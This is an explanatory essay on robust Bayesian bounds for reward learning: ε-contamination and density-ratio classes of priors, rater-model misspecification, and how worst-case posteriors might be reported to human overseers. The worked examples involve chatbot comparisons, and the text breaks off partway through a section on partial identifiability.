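# Robust Bayesian bounds on inferred human preferences, and whether to report the worst case to overseers

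## How AI systems infer preferences from feedback, and why the prior is in doubt

Reward learning is the part of AI research that tries to infer what people want from what they choose, say or do. Developers use it because nobody can write down in advance everything a household robot or chatbot should take into account. The system uses people's behaviour or judgments to estimate a reward function, which scores outcomes or behaviour and serves as a model of what a person wants. It then acts to score well on that estimate.

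An estimate of human preferences depends on the prior as well as the feedback. The prior is the set of probabilities assigned to the candidate reward functions before any feedback arrives, and the posterior is those probabilities updated on the feedback. A wrong prior can produce a wrong posterior. Robust Bayesian analysis, a branch of statistics, replaces the single prior with a class of priors and reports the lowest and highest answers that the class allows. For human preferences, this could give the people overseeing an AI system a range, or only the bad end of the range, instead of a single number. It is not known whether that would help them, and no published study seems to have applied a class of priors to human reward functions and then tested the resulting ranges with overseers.

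### From comparisons to a posterior

For chatbots, the usual feedback is a comparison between two answers. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgments on chatbot answers. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions change, and advised checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer, perhaps because it gave the right name. But it was also longer and more cautious, so a reward function based on length or caution would explain the choice just as well.

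To turn choices into evidence, a designer needs a likelihood, or rater model: the assumed probability of each piece of feedback, given a reward function. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the span from 0 to 1. With equal scores the rater picks either answer half the time. A lead of one point gives the better answer a 73% chance, and a lead of three points gives it 95%. Only the difference counts, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing that a comparison could reveal. (This is the most harmless example of reward functions that no amount of feedback can separate.)

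By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of a reward function is proportional to its prior probability times the likelihood of the feedback. In an invented case with only two candidate functions, one scores accuracy and the other scores length. The rater sees a short correct answer beside a long wrong one. The accuracy function scores the correct answer one point higher, and the length function scores the long answer one point higher. The rater picks the correct answer, a choice with probability 0.73 if the rater wants accuracy and 0.27 if the rater wants length, so it multiplies the odds on accuracy by about 2.7. Three such choices multiply the odds by about 20. After those three choices, a designer who began at even odds is 95% sure of accuracy, one who began at 10% is 69% sure, and one who began at 1% is 17% sure.

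Ramachandran and Amir applied this approach to reward learning in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007). They worked from demonstrations, which are records of what an expert did in each situation, and assumed that the probability of an action grows exponentially with its long-run value to the expert. They inferred a distribution over reward functions because the same behaviour usually has more than one explanation. In a toy problem with four states, at least three quite different kinds of reward function explained the expert's behaviour. They also proved that the policy with the smallest expected loss over the posterior is the best policy for the average reward function. This result is convenient, but it also means that a mistake in the prior can change the average and therefore the chosen policy.

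Most chatbot training does not compute the full posterior. Developers instead fit a reward model, a neural network that learns from human comparisons to score a system's outputs. As Liu and colleagues describe, they fit it by maximum likelihood, keeping the one reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable. An algorithm can contain a prior even when none is stated. Ramachandran and Amir showed that an earlier reward-learning algorithm with no stated prior gives the same answer as theirs with a Laplacian prior, which favours rewards near zero, provided that the expert acts optimally and the learner sees the whole policy.

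### Three errors to keep apart

Statisticians call an assumption misspecified when it does not describe the real situation. In reward learning, the prior, the rater model and the hypothesis space (the set of reward functions under consideration) can each be misspecified, and the remedies differ.

A wrong prior is the easiest of these errors to correct, at least in theory. If the prior gives the true reward function some probability, and feedback can distinguish it from the alternatives, then enough feedback will outweigh the prior. In the invented case, the designer who began at 1% needs seven consistent choices to pass 90%. A real system with many candidate reward functions and noisy raters may need more feedback than anyone will collect.

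More feedback does not correct a wrong model of the rater, and it can make the system more confident in a wrong conclusion. Suppose a hurried rater picks long answers because they look helpful, a habit that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists among the weaknesses of preference data. The system then counts every such choice as evidence for a reward function that favours length. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with known biases, such as short-sightedness and excessive optimism, and ran exact Bayesian inference on their behaviour. They found that treating a systematically biased person as merely noisy could do worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior. Modelling the right type of bias, even at the wrong strength, worked better than assuming the person was noisy but rational. A biased person whom the system modelled correctly could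 reveal more about the reward than a perfectly rational one.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that a small error in the rater model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. They prove that when actions are continuous, for any dataset there is a possible human who differs arbitrarily little from the assumed model but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. (The squared error exceeds half the largest that the space of rewards permits.) Their construction is adversarial, since it places the human's quirks on exactly the actions in the dataset. If human behaviour varies smoothly with the reward, in a sense they make precise, the expected error grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model. Their experiments with simulated biases and with real players of a lunar-landing game support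 this more hopeful result, though they also give a simple navigation problem that breaks the smoothness condition. Some departures from the rater model are large. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No assignment of scores under Bradley–Terry makes all three of those preferences more likely than not.

The system's list of candidate objectives may also omit the true one. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, describe a person who pushes a robot arm down because cups should stay close to the table. None of the robot's candidate objectives includes distance to the table, so an ordinary Bayesian update treats the push as evidence for some other objective. They propose estimating, along with the objective,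 how well any candidate explains the person's input, so that the robot learns little when none does. They concede that a richer list of candidates makes the problem harder to detect, because some wrong candidate will usually fit the latest push fairly well.

An omitted reward function has a prior probability of zero, and no evidence can raise it. If every prior in a class omits the true reward function, the resulting range omits it too. If the rater model is wrong, the analyst gets a careful range around the wrong answer. Part of the rater model can, however, be moved into the prior. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, 2011) calls the 2007 likelihood "ad hoc" and puts a prior on how rational the person is as well as on the reward. Doubt about the rater then becomes doubt about a prior, but only for the kinds of irrationality that the designer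 has included.

### No census of true preferences

A doctor interpreting a blood test starts from the share of similar patients who have the disease. If that share is in doubt, a hospital can check it by counting confirmed diagnoses, but nobody can check a prior over reward functions this way. Ramachandran and Amir assumed that the expert's reward comes from a "(known) prior distribution" and offered several to suit different problems: uniform for complete ignorance, Gaussian or Laplacian where most situations carry negligible reward, and others for planning problems and adventure games. These priors are sensible, but the tests used simulated agents whose rewards the experimenters had written themselves.

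Asking people does not solve this problem. Chan and colleagues imagine an experimenter who collects pairs of behaviours and reward functions from human subjects. The experimenter would have to infer the reward functions from what the subjects did or reported, using some assumption about their biases. If that assumption were wrong, the experiment would repeat the error. According to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), a general preference for simple explanations does not identify the right answer either.

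There may not even be a stable preference to check against. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that some raters have no settled view on a question and answer because the task requires it. In two feedback datasets, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. They expect preferences to be stable where one answer is clearly better. The problem is concentrated in contested and value-laden questions, where a designer also has the least idea what prior to use.

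Good priors are still useful. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) tests a prior that draws on a prediction of which task features the initial reward leaves underspecified. After five questions, this prior outperformed a standard one by 13.0% on average. When the prediction wrongly flagged a feature, the system initially performed worse than one with the correct prior. The experimenters could measure both effects because they knew the true reward.

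An older experiment tested deliberately bad priors with human data. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, filmed 17 people watching a simulated taxi earn or lose money for them. The taxi earned 6 for a passenger and lost 1 for a roadblock and 5 for a parked car. A neural network learned to predict the type of event from the watcher's face. The researchers used its predictions to infer which object carried which reward, choosing among six possible rankings.

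They then asked whether the inference could recover from a prior that gave the correct ranking low probability. They tried six priors, though not all six gave it low probability. One was uniform. The rest put a chosen share of probability on a single ranking and spread the remainder evenly over the other five. The favoured ranking was the true one, its exact reverse, or a "second best" ranking that placed the passenger correctly but swapped the two penalties. In four of the six cases, the inference recovered the true ranking after enough events.

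The prior that was hardest to overcome put 0.9 on the second-best ranking and 0.02 on the true one, favoring the wrong ranking by 45 to 1. It was harder to overcome than any prior built on the reversed ranking, probably because participants' faces looked much the same after a small penalty as after a large one, so the feedback was weakest where this prior was wrong. Cui and colleagues concluded that the inference is sensitive to the prior and advised starting from a uniform one unless there is a reason to use another. They could count four successes out of six only because they had set the true rewards themselves, through the participants' pay.

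### A committee of priors

The advice to start with a uniform prior is reasonable for six rankings but harder to follow for a continuous quantity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) reports an argument that uniform probabilities over a quantity are not uniform over its inverse, although the two describe the same thing. A prior meant to express no opinion therefore depends on how the analyst writes the problem down.

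The alternative to choosing a single prior is to keep every prior that the analyst is unwilling to rule out and update each of them on the same feedback. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such a set to a committee with one opinion per member. A credal set is a set of this kind that is convex, so any blend of two of its priors also belongs to it, and closed, so it includes its own boundary. After the update, the lower posterior is the smallest value that any member of the set gives to a stated quantity, and the upper posterior is the largest. In the invented case, a set with every prior from 1% to 50% on accuracy gives a range from 17% to 95% after three choices. These bounds depend on which priors the analyst includes, and Berger and Berliner's contamination class is one disciplined way to decide that.

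A single probability of one half can describe both a coin that came up heads in 50 of 100 tosses and a coin nobody has ever tossed. A range distinguishes them, because the committee can agree on one half for the tossed coin while its estimates for the untossed coin can spread from 0 to 1.

"Worst-case posterior" can mean at least three things. The simplest is one end of a range for a stated quantity, here the 17% for accuracy. Each quantity has its own worst end, and these may not all be possible at once. Suppose an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. The lowest possible probability of drawing blue is zero, and so is the lowest for yellow, but both cannot be zero in the same urn because 60 of its marbles are one or the other.

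Other writers may mean a complete posterior, the one that follows from the least favourable prior in the class. With two reward functions this looks like the same thing, since 17% on accuracy leaves 83% on length. With thousands of reward functions the difference is large. A prior chosen because it is the worst for one question also affects the answers to every other question, and those answers may be mild or absurd, so the resulting posterior is not a cautious view of the person in general.

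The phrase can also refer to the belief behind a cautious decision. Under the maximin rule, an agent chooses the act whose lowest expected value over the class is highest; *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes agents that plan with such lower expectations. Suppose the chatbot in the invented case can give the accurate answer, give the long one, or ask the rater first. An answer that matches the rater's preference is worth 1, a mismatched one is worth 0, and asking is worth 0.6 either way. The accurate answer can be worth as little as 0.17 and the long one as little as 0.05, so the chatbot asks under this rule. An ordinary agent with a single posterior would ask only if it put the probability that the rater prefers accuracy between 40% and 60%, so the belief that would justify asking is in the middle of the range,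 well above the 17% at its lower end.

Some methods described as "pessimistic" do not use a class of priors. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives a score equal to the posterior mean minus a penalty proportional to the posterior variance. This penalty guards against the uncertainty represented in that single posterior. But if a bad prior has concentrated the posterior around a wrong value, the variance is small and so is the penalty.

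### What overseers decide

An overseer is a person or body that can approve, correct or stop an AI system. It may be a user who has to confirm a purchase before an assistant makes it, an engineer who can retrain the reward model, or a safety board that can withhold a release. Overseers differ from raters, who supply the feedback, although one person can be both. Overseers need the inference to help them decide whether to let an action go ahead, collect more feedback, change the system's assumptions, or shut the system down.

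Suppose the overseer of the hypothetical chatbot approves an answer style only when the probability that the rater wants it is at least 90%. If the report gives only the posterior from even prior odds, 95%, the overseer approves the accurate style. If the report gives the range, 17% to 95%, the overseer can see that the decision depends on the prior, and a sensible overseer would probably ask for more comparisons. If the report gives only the worst case, 17%, it looks like evidence that the rater prefers long answers, even though all three choices went the other way. The overseer could not tell from that number whether the feedback counted against the accurate style or there was just too little of it.

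## Berger and Berliner's contamination class, worked on a small set of comparisons

Picking a class of priors by hand, as in the chatbot example, is easy with two candidate reward functions but tedious with fifty, because the designer has to set a lower and an upper limit for each one and keep all the limits compatible. The ε-contamination class needs much less from the designer, who supplies the prior they would have used anyway and a number for how much of it they are prepared to doubt.

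Sivaganesan (1993), in *Range of the Posterior Probability of an Interval*, credits the statistician I. J. Good with the idea that vague prior knowledge calls for a class of distributions. In 1973 Huber used a contamination class to find the range of a posterior probability, and in 1984 James Berger made the general case for robust Bayesian analysis. Lavine (1987), in *Prior Influence in Bayesian Statistics*, quotes a later statement of Berger's that sets a demanding standard: an answer is good only if any reasonable prior and any reasonable model of the data would lead to roughly the same one. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, studied the class in detail. It contains every prior of the form

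π = (1 − ε)π0 + εq

Here π0 is the reference prior, ε is the share of it in doubt, and q is the contamination. At ε = 0.1, the designer keeps nine tenths of the original prior and lets an adversary choose how to distribute the last tenth. Berger and Berliner considered an adversary who can choose any q, as well as adversaries who must respect some limit on the prior's shape. Allowing any q gives the simplest formulas.

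### Deriving the bounds

Let f(θ) be the probability of the observed feedback x if θ is the true reward function, and let m be the average of f under the reference prior. Take any set C of reward functions, for instance all those that favour honesty. The reference posterior of C is π0(C|x). Bayes' rule gives the posterior under a contaminated prior:

π(C|x) = [(1−ε)·m·π0(C|x) + ε·a] / [(1−ε)·m + ε·(a + b)]

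The adversary controls only a and b. The term a is the part of q's average likelihood that comes from reward functions inside C, and b is the part that comes from outside. The fraction goes up when a grows and down when b grows. An adversary who wants C to look as probable as possible therefore puts nothing outside C, and puts the whole of q on the member of C under which the feedback was most probable. That makes b zero and a equal to the largest value of f in C, written "sup f over C":

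upper posterior = [(1−ε)·m·π0(C|x) + ε·sup f over C] / [(1−ε)·m + ε·sup f over C]

To make C look as improbable as possible, the adversary does the reverse and puts all of q on the best-fitting reward function outside C:

lower posterior = (1−ε)·m·π0(C|x) / [(1−ε)·m + ε·sup f outside C]

These formulas can be computed without searching through priors. An ordinary Bayesian analysis already gives m and π0(C|x), so the only other quantities needed are the largest likelihood inside C and the largest outside it.

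The contaminated posterior is a weighted average of the posterior from π0 and the posterior from q. The weight on q starts at ε and grows if the feedback was more probable under q than under π0, so a weight of 0.1 before the feedback can be much larger afterwards.

### Candour, flattery and an imitation of candour

Suppose a chatbot's designer has three hypotheses about what a person wants. Under H1 the person wants candid answers, under H2 flattery, and under H3 answers that merely look candid, with a blunt tone and perhaps a brief admission of doubt, whatever their substance. The reference prior gives these hypotheses probabilities of 0.89, 0.10 and 0.01. In each comparison the rater sees one candid answer and one flattering answer, and picks the candid one with probability 0.8 under H1 or H3 and 0.2 under H2. The designer sets ε at 0.1.

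Every candid choice favours H1 and H3 over H2 by a factor of four, and every flattering choice cancels one candid choice. If the rater picks the candid answer in 3 comparisons out of 5, the net lead is one choice. Only ratios of likelihoods matter, so f can be set to 1 for H2 and 4 for H1 and H3. Then m = 0.89×4 + 0.10×1 + 0.01×4 = 3.70. The product m·π0(C|x) is just prior times likelihood, summed over C, so the upper posteriors are

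H2: (0.9×0.10 + 0.1×1) / (0.9×3.70 + 0.1×1) = 0.19/3.43 = 5.5%

H3: (0.9×0.04 + 0.1×4) / (0.9×3.70 + 0.1×4) = 0.436/3.73 = 11.7%

With 12 candid choices out of 20, the proportion is the same but the net lead is four choices, so H1 and H3 fit 4⁴ = 256 times better than H2. The same arithmetic gives the last column below. Each cell shows the reference value, followed by the range in brackets.

| | Before feedback | 3 candid of 5 | 12 candid of 20 |
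|---|---|---|---|
| H1, candour | 89% (80.1–90.1%) | 96.2% (85.9–96.6%) | 98.8% (88.0–99.0%) |
| H2, flattery | 10% (9–19%) | 2.7% (2.4–5.5%) | 0.04% (0.04–0.09%) |
| H3, imitation | 1% (0.9–10.9%) | 1.1% (1.0–11.7%) | 1.1% (1.0–12.0%) |

The feedback settles the question of flattery. Even a designer who had started with 19% on H2 would be down to less than a tenth of a percent. It does nothing for the question of imitation, because H1 and H3 predict the same choices and no comparison of this kind can separate them. Their ratio after twenty comparisons is whatever it was before the first. The upper end for H3 even creeps up a little, since the probability that H2 loses has to go somewhere. (This is milder than dilation, the term that Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, use when conditioning makes a range uniformly less precise.)

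The single posterior doesn't show this difference. It gives H1 a probability of almost 99% after twenty comparisons, which looks like a successful inference. Most of that figure comes from the feedback, which eliminated H2, but the part that concerns H3 is almost unchanged from the designer's original guess.

The rater model in the example may also be wrong, which the ranges don't show. A rater who wants candour should pick the candid answer 80% of the time, but this one did so only 60% of the time. If H1 or H3 were true, the chance of 12 or fewer candid choices in 20 would be about 3%. The contamination class varies only the prior, so its figure of 0.09% for flattery assumes that the rater model is right. Pericchi (1998), in *Sets of Prior Probabilities and Bayesian Robustness*, remarks that imprecision in the model of the data is typically more important than imprecision in the prior, though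 he thinks statisticians handle it better by comparing and testing models. Caprio, Papagiannouli and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Predictive Uncertainty and Double Descent in Contaminated Bayesian Random Features*, contaminate both the prior and the model of the data. In their regression model, a second parameter, η, can represent the largest share of observations that the analyst expects to be corrupt. A reward-learning version could use η for careless ratings.

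### How much doubt a conclusion survives

The choice of 0.1 for ε was arbitrary. A designer can avoid making this choice by fixing the conclusion and finding the breakdown ε, which is the smallest ε at which some prior in the class no longer supports that conclusion.

Take the conclusion that H1 is more likely than not. With a great deal of feedback H2 drops out, and the lower posterior of H1 becomes

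0.89(1−ε) / [0.90(1−ε) + ε]

Setting this equal to one half gives ε = 0.44/0.94, or about 0.47. At that point the contaminated prior gives H1 and H3 the same probability, about 0.473 each, and the feedback cannot break the tie. So the conclusion is fairly robust, since the designer would have to give an adversary almost half of the prior before it failed. But the feedback hardly makes it more robust. The breakdown ε is 0.44 before any feedback, 0.46 after five comparisons and 0.47 after twenty, and a million more comparisons would leave it at 0.47.

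By contrast, the breakdown ε for the conclusion that flattery has a probability below 10% rises from 0.23 after five comparisons to 0.96 after twenty, as it should when the feedback supports a conclusion. Tracking the breakdown ε as comparisons come in would show a designer which beliefs are informed by the raters' comparisons and which still depend on the prior.

The same ε can also support a lenient conclusion but not a stricter one. The overseer from the earlier example approves an answer style only at 90% or more. For H1 to reach 90% under every prior in the class, ε must be below about 0.08, however much feedback arrives. At ε = 0.1, this overseer does not approve, and collecting more comparisons would not help.

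### A defect in larger models

Letting the adversary choose any contaminating prior is tolerable with three hypotheses. It becomes a problem when the reward function has continuous weights, such as how many points a rater gives for accuracy and how many for brevity.

Suppose a single weight has a standard normal prior, and each piece of feedback is a direct reading of the weight with standard normal noise. This assumption is generous, because comparisons are less informative than direct readings. The usual report is a 95% credible interval, which holds 95% of the posterior probability. Suppose also that the average reading equals the prior mean, so the feedback and the prior agree. With ε = 0.1 and unrestricted q, more data weakens the guarantee, and the lower posterior of that interval falls from 81% after 100 readings to 36% after 10,000 and 5.5% after a million.

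The cause is a prior that puts its free tenth on a single point just outside the interval, which fits the data nearly as well as the best point. The reference prior spreads its probability over a wide range of values, most of which the data have now ruled out, so its average likelihood m falls further and further behind. Gustafson and Wasserman's *Local Sensitivity Diagnostics for Bayesian Inference* (1995) gives the rate. In a model with d parameters and n observations, under the usual regularity conditions, the maximum likelihood exceeds m by a factor that grows like n^(d/2). The lower bound's denominator therefore becomes much larger than its numerator. Because the exponent increases with the number of parameters, the problem is much worse in larger models. With ten weights instead of one, a hundred readings are enough to push the lower posterior of the 95% region below one in 100,000.

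Nobody holds the prior that has this effect. Holding it would mean being certain of the answer to three decimal places before seeing any data, and being very slightly wrong. The adversary can construct this prior only by picking q after seeing the feedback.

Sivaganesan (1996), in *Asymptotics of Some Local and Global Robustness Measures*, notes that for most classes of priors the ranges shrink to zero as data accumulate, but the guarantee fails for a set that shrinks as fast as the usual credible interval. After 10,000 readings, widening the interval from 1.96 posterior standard deviations on each side to 4 raises its lower posterior from 36% to 99.6%. The probability that the weight is positive, or larger than some fixed threshold, also becomes secure eventually unless the truth lies exactly on the threshold. These probabilities are often more useful to an overseer than the interval.

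Larger classes have worse problems. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013), in *Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World*, let the model of the data vary along with the prior. They require only that the alternatives match any chosen number of summary features of the data-generating distribution, or lie arbitrarily close to it in a standard distance. With finitely precise measurements, the posterior can still be as wrong as possible, whatever the sample size. Requiring the alternatives to be close to the model is therefore too weak on its own, and the analyst also has to restrict their shape.

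### Ruling out the priors nobody holds

One natural restriction is to require q to have a single peak. Sivaganesan and Berger (1989), in *Ranges of Posterior Measures for Priors with Unimodal Contaminations*, derived the ranges of the posterior mean, the variance and the probability of a set for unimodal q, and for q that is both unimodal and symmetric. If the peak is fixed at the centre of the reference prior, any unimodal q is a mixture of uniform distributions, each stretching from the peak to some point. An adversary who wants to reach a value favoured by the data must then spread probability all the way from the peak to that value, and can no longer put a spike just outside the interval. q's average likelihood then shrinks relative to the maximum at about the same rate as m does. Sivaganesan proved that, under such contaminations, the maximum amount by which the posterior mean can exceed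 the best-fitting value shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

Sivaganesan's 1993 paper measures the improvement in an example with one normal observation with variance 1, a normal reference prior with mean 0 and variance 2, and ε = 0.1. The class is slightly different, since it requires the whole contaminated prior to keep a single peak at the original place. It also allows a cap on the height of that peak, because without one the adversary could put all of the 10% contamination there. When the observation is 1, the posterior probability of the reference 95% interval lies between 94.5% and 95.1%, compared with 86% to 96% under the unrestricted formulas. When the observation is 3, well out in the tail of what the prior predicted, the range is 86.1% to 96.3% for the single-peaked class and 55% to 97% for the unrestricted class.

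The restricted range is narrow when the prior and the data agree, and it widens when they conflict. An ordinary 95% interval has the same nominal probability in both cases. This widening is desirable in reward learning, because feedback that is improbable under the prior is a reason to re-examine the prior.

The analyst can also choose a better set to report. *A Robust Bayesian Interpretation of Likelihood Regions* (Wasserman, 1989) shows that likelihood regions, which contain every value whose likelihood exceeds some cutoff, lose relatively little posterior probability when the prior is contaminated. This is because a set's lower bound depends on the likelihood of the best-fitting value it leaves out, and falls as that likelihood rises. In the example with an observation of 3, the reference interval runs from 0.40 to 3.60 and stops only 0.6 above the observation. An interval centred on the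 observation, from 0.66 to 5.34, has the same 95% probability under the reference prior, but its lower posterior probability is 90% instead of 55%, even when the adversary can choose any contamination. It is almost 50% longer, which seems acceptable for that gain.

Whether a single peak is reasonable depends on what the designer is modelling. It probably is for one rater's taste for longer answers, since mild tastes are common and extreme ones are rare. A population in which some people want a full explanation and others want one line may have two peaks, and a single-peaked class would then exclude the true distribution. For a list of hypotheses like candour, flattery and imitation, a single peak has no obvious meaning, because the hypotheses have no natural order along which the prior could rise and fall.

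Shape restrictions don't remove every kind of sensitivity either. Gustafson and Wasserman measure sensitivity as the change in the whole posterior divided by the change in the prior that caused it. By that measure, sensitivity can still grow like n^(d/2) when every prior in the class has a density below a common ceiling, so banning spikes is not enough. This happens because a small bump in the prior near the best-fitting value barely alters the prior as a whole, but sits where the posterior has concentrated. Cvetković and Lie (2025), in *Upper and lower bounds for local Lipschitz stability of Bayesian posteriors*, similarly find by another route that posteriors in general become more sensitive to changes in the prior as they become more concentrated. Gustafson, in *Local sensitivity of posterior expectations*, finds that the class of changes has to become less rich as the number of parameters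 increases if the measure is to behave sensibly. A neural reward model has so many parameters that a contamination class over all of them would need very severe restrictions, and it is hard to say what doubt the class would still represent. A class over a few named features of the reward looks much more promising.

### Doubting ratios instead of shares

In a density-ratio class, the designer chooses a lower curve l(θ) and an upper curve u(θ), and admits any prior that fits between them after rescaling. These limits replace the share of probability that a contamination class lets the adversary place freely. In the simplest version, l(θ) is the reference prior and u(θ) is k times the reference prior. The designer then claims that the reference prior gives the relative probability of any two reward functions to within a factor of k.

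In this version the bounds need almost no calculation. For any set of reward functions, the posterior odds range from the reference odds divided by k to the reference odds times k. This holds for any amount of feedback and any number of parameters, so the defect disappears. With k = 3, a 95% credible set has a posterior probability between 86% and 98%, whether there are ten observations or ten million.

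With k = 3, the upper posterior of H3 after twenty comparisons is 3.3%, compared with 12% under the contamination class. The lower posterior of H1 is 96.6%, so the overseer who insists on 90% now approves. The decision reversed because the class of priors changed, while the feedback, the rater model and the reference prior stayed the same.

The results differ because contamination is additive, while a density ratio is multiplicative. Contamination can add up to ten percentage points to any hypothesis, which takes H3 from 1% to 10.9%, an elevenfold increase. Under a density ratio, a small probability stays small unless k is large, so the overseer's approval holds until k reaches about 9.5. The designer therefore has to consider whether the 1% could be wrong by a factor of ten relative to H1, and for a hypothesis that nobody has ever measured, it easily could be. People who write down 1% for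 something they consider far-fetched are often not distinguishing it from 10%, and using k = 3 would assume more precision than they have. If the designer lists a reward function but gives it a prior probability of zero, no value of k can raise that probability, while an unrestricted contamination can raise it to ε.

When the two curves differ in shape, the arithmetic is only slightly longer. Write l̂ and û for the curves after rescaling each to a total probability of 1, and r for the ratio of the area under u to the area under l. Wang, Evans and Nott (2025), in *Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference*, give the lower probability of a set as

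l̂(C) / [l̂(C) + r·û(outside C)]

After feedback, the same formula applies with each curve multiplied by the likelihood, because updating every prior in a density-ratio class produces another density-ratio class. Averaging over all but one parameter also produces a density-ratio class. Wang and colleagues cite a 1992 theorem of Wasserman's that no other kind of class has both properties. The analyst can therefore treat l̂ and û as ordinary priors, compute a posterior for each, and recover the bounds for the whole class from those two posteriors.

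Wang and colleagues contribute a way to compute these bounds when nobody can write down the likelihood. In some models, one can simulate data for any given parameters but cannot compute the probability of the data actually observed. Neural networks trained on many simulated pairs of parameters and data can produce an approximate posterior for whatever data arrive, and the method uses networks of this kind to obtain the bounds. It could plausibly be applied to people, because it is easier to write a program that imitates a hurried or short-sighted rater than to derive a formula for the probability of each choice such a rater might make.

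The method also helps detect conflict between the feedback and the class of priors, which is indicated by a suspiciously large r after the update. Feedback multiplies r by the probability of the feedback under û divided by its probability under l̂. If û is the broader curve and the feedback falls where l̂ is close to zero, the new r is large and so is the set of posteriors.

Choosing the curves is the difficult part. Pericchi acknowledges this and relays a suggestion to use the designer's prior for the lower curve and a "non-informative" prior for the upper one, scaled so that the two touch at the peak. Wang and colleagues describe a procedure for a single parameter. An expert gives ranges for several quantiles, the analyst picks families of curves with sensible shapes, and an optimiser finds the smallest class that satisfies the expert's ranges. Choosing the curves is much harder with several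 parameters. If a designer allows a factor of 3 on each of ten independent weights and multiplies the curves together, the joint class allows a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000.

### Who chooses ε and q?

A critic could object that this approach is no less arbitrary than choosing a single prior. The designer could not justify that prior, and now has to justify a reference prior, an ε and a set of permitted contaminations. The objection is fair, because the overseer's decision in this example changed with the class.

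Part of the reply is that a class is easier to defend than a single prior. The designer need only argue that the right probability for H3 lies somewhere inside the class, not that it is 1%. Pericchi separates two standards for judging a class. The stricter one requires every prior in the class to be a belief that a sensible person might hold. Under the other, only the behaviour of the class as a whole matters, and strange members do no harm if the bounds are sensible. The prior that gives H3 10.9% easily meets the stricter standard, but a prior with a spike just outside a credible interval does not. That is a good reason to accept the unrestricted bounds in the small example and to reject them for continuous weights.

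The value of ε is harder to defend. Berger and Berliner describe it as the amount of error in π0 that the analyst considers possible, but this doesn't explain how to arrive at 0.1. Caprio and colleagues call it an ambiguity budget. When there is no outside information to fix it, they recommend showing how the results change over a grid of plausible values, and they leave automatic selection to future work. The breakdown ε summarizes such a grid in one number, though it still depends on π0 and on the kind of contamination. A breakdown ε of 0.47 for "H1 is more likely than not" corresponds to a density-ratio factor of 89 (0.89/0.01), and some designers will find it easier to ask whether they could have been wrong by that factor.

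A single ε for every part of the prior may also be too crude. Moreno, Martinez and Cano (1996), in *Local Robustness and Influence for Contamination Classes of Prior Distributions*, argue that people are usually surer about the middle of a prior than about its tails, and suggest values from 0.1 in the middle up to 0.4 in the tails. They also show how to find which part of the prior an answer depends on. In their example, the analyst wants the probability that a parameter is at most zero. The analyst has fixed the prior probabilities of a middle interval and two tails, so q may rearrange probability only within each. With ε = 0.2 throughout and an observation of zero, the posterior range is 21 percentage points wide. Contaminating only the middle gives a range of 17 points, and contaminating only one tail gives 3. So the analyst should next ask the expert how the middle's probability divides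 at zero. With that answer, the range falls to about 9 points.

This seems to be the most practical use of the method. A designer who ran the same analysis on the three hypotheses would learn that nearly all the remaining doubt comes from the 1% assigned to H3, and could spend the next day working on that number instead of on another thousand comparisons.

A more orthodox Bayesian might answer that the designer should average over q, since uncertainty about q is just more uncertainty. If the free tenth goes equally to the three hypotheses, H3 ends up with 4.8% after a great deal of feedback. That number is usable, but it depends on the equal split, which has no more evidence behind it than the original 1% did, and a reader who sees only the 4.8% can't know that.

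Berger and Berliner were mainly interested in letting the data choose the prior. Their Type-II maximum likelihood method picks the prior in the class that makes the observed data most probable, then uses that prior alone. This is attractive because the method relies less on π0 when the data contradict it. In the normal example with unrestricted q, the method puts the free tenth of the prior probability on the observed value. After updating, that spike has a weight of 19% when the observation is 1 and 46% when it is 3. The danger is that, in the second case, the posterior gives a 46% chance that the parameter is exactly 3 purely because the observation was 3. Restricting the shape of q helps here too, because the method must then raise the prior over an interval instead of at a point.

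On the three hypotheses it fails for a different reason. Many priors tie for best at predicting twelve candid choices out of twenty, because the free tenth can go on H1, on H3, or on both in any proportion. Depending on how the software breaks the tie, the posterior probability of the imitation of candour is 1% or 12%.

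## Reward functions that no amount of feedback can separate

In the chatbot example, no number of comparisons could distinguish candour from an imitation of it. This kind of ambiguity is normal in reward learning. How much it matters depends on the kind of feedback and on what the system will do with the reward function it infers.

The feasible set is the set of all reward functions that fit the feedback equally well. Economists have the same problem with models of markets and monetary policy. They call this set the identified set, and they call a quantity "set-identified" if data can narrow it down to a set but no further.

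### What each kind of feedback leaves open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which reward functions remain indistinguishable under several kinds of feedback. They generously assumed that the feedback is unlimited and the rater model is exactly right. In their setting, an agent takes actions to move from state to state and earns a reward at each step. A trajectory is a record of these steps, its return is the sum of its rewards (with later ones discounted), and a policy is a rule for choosing actions.

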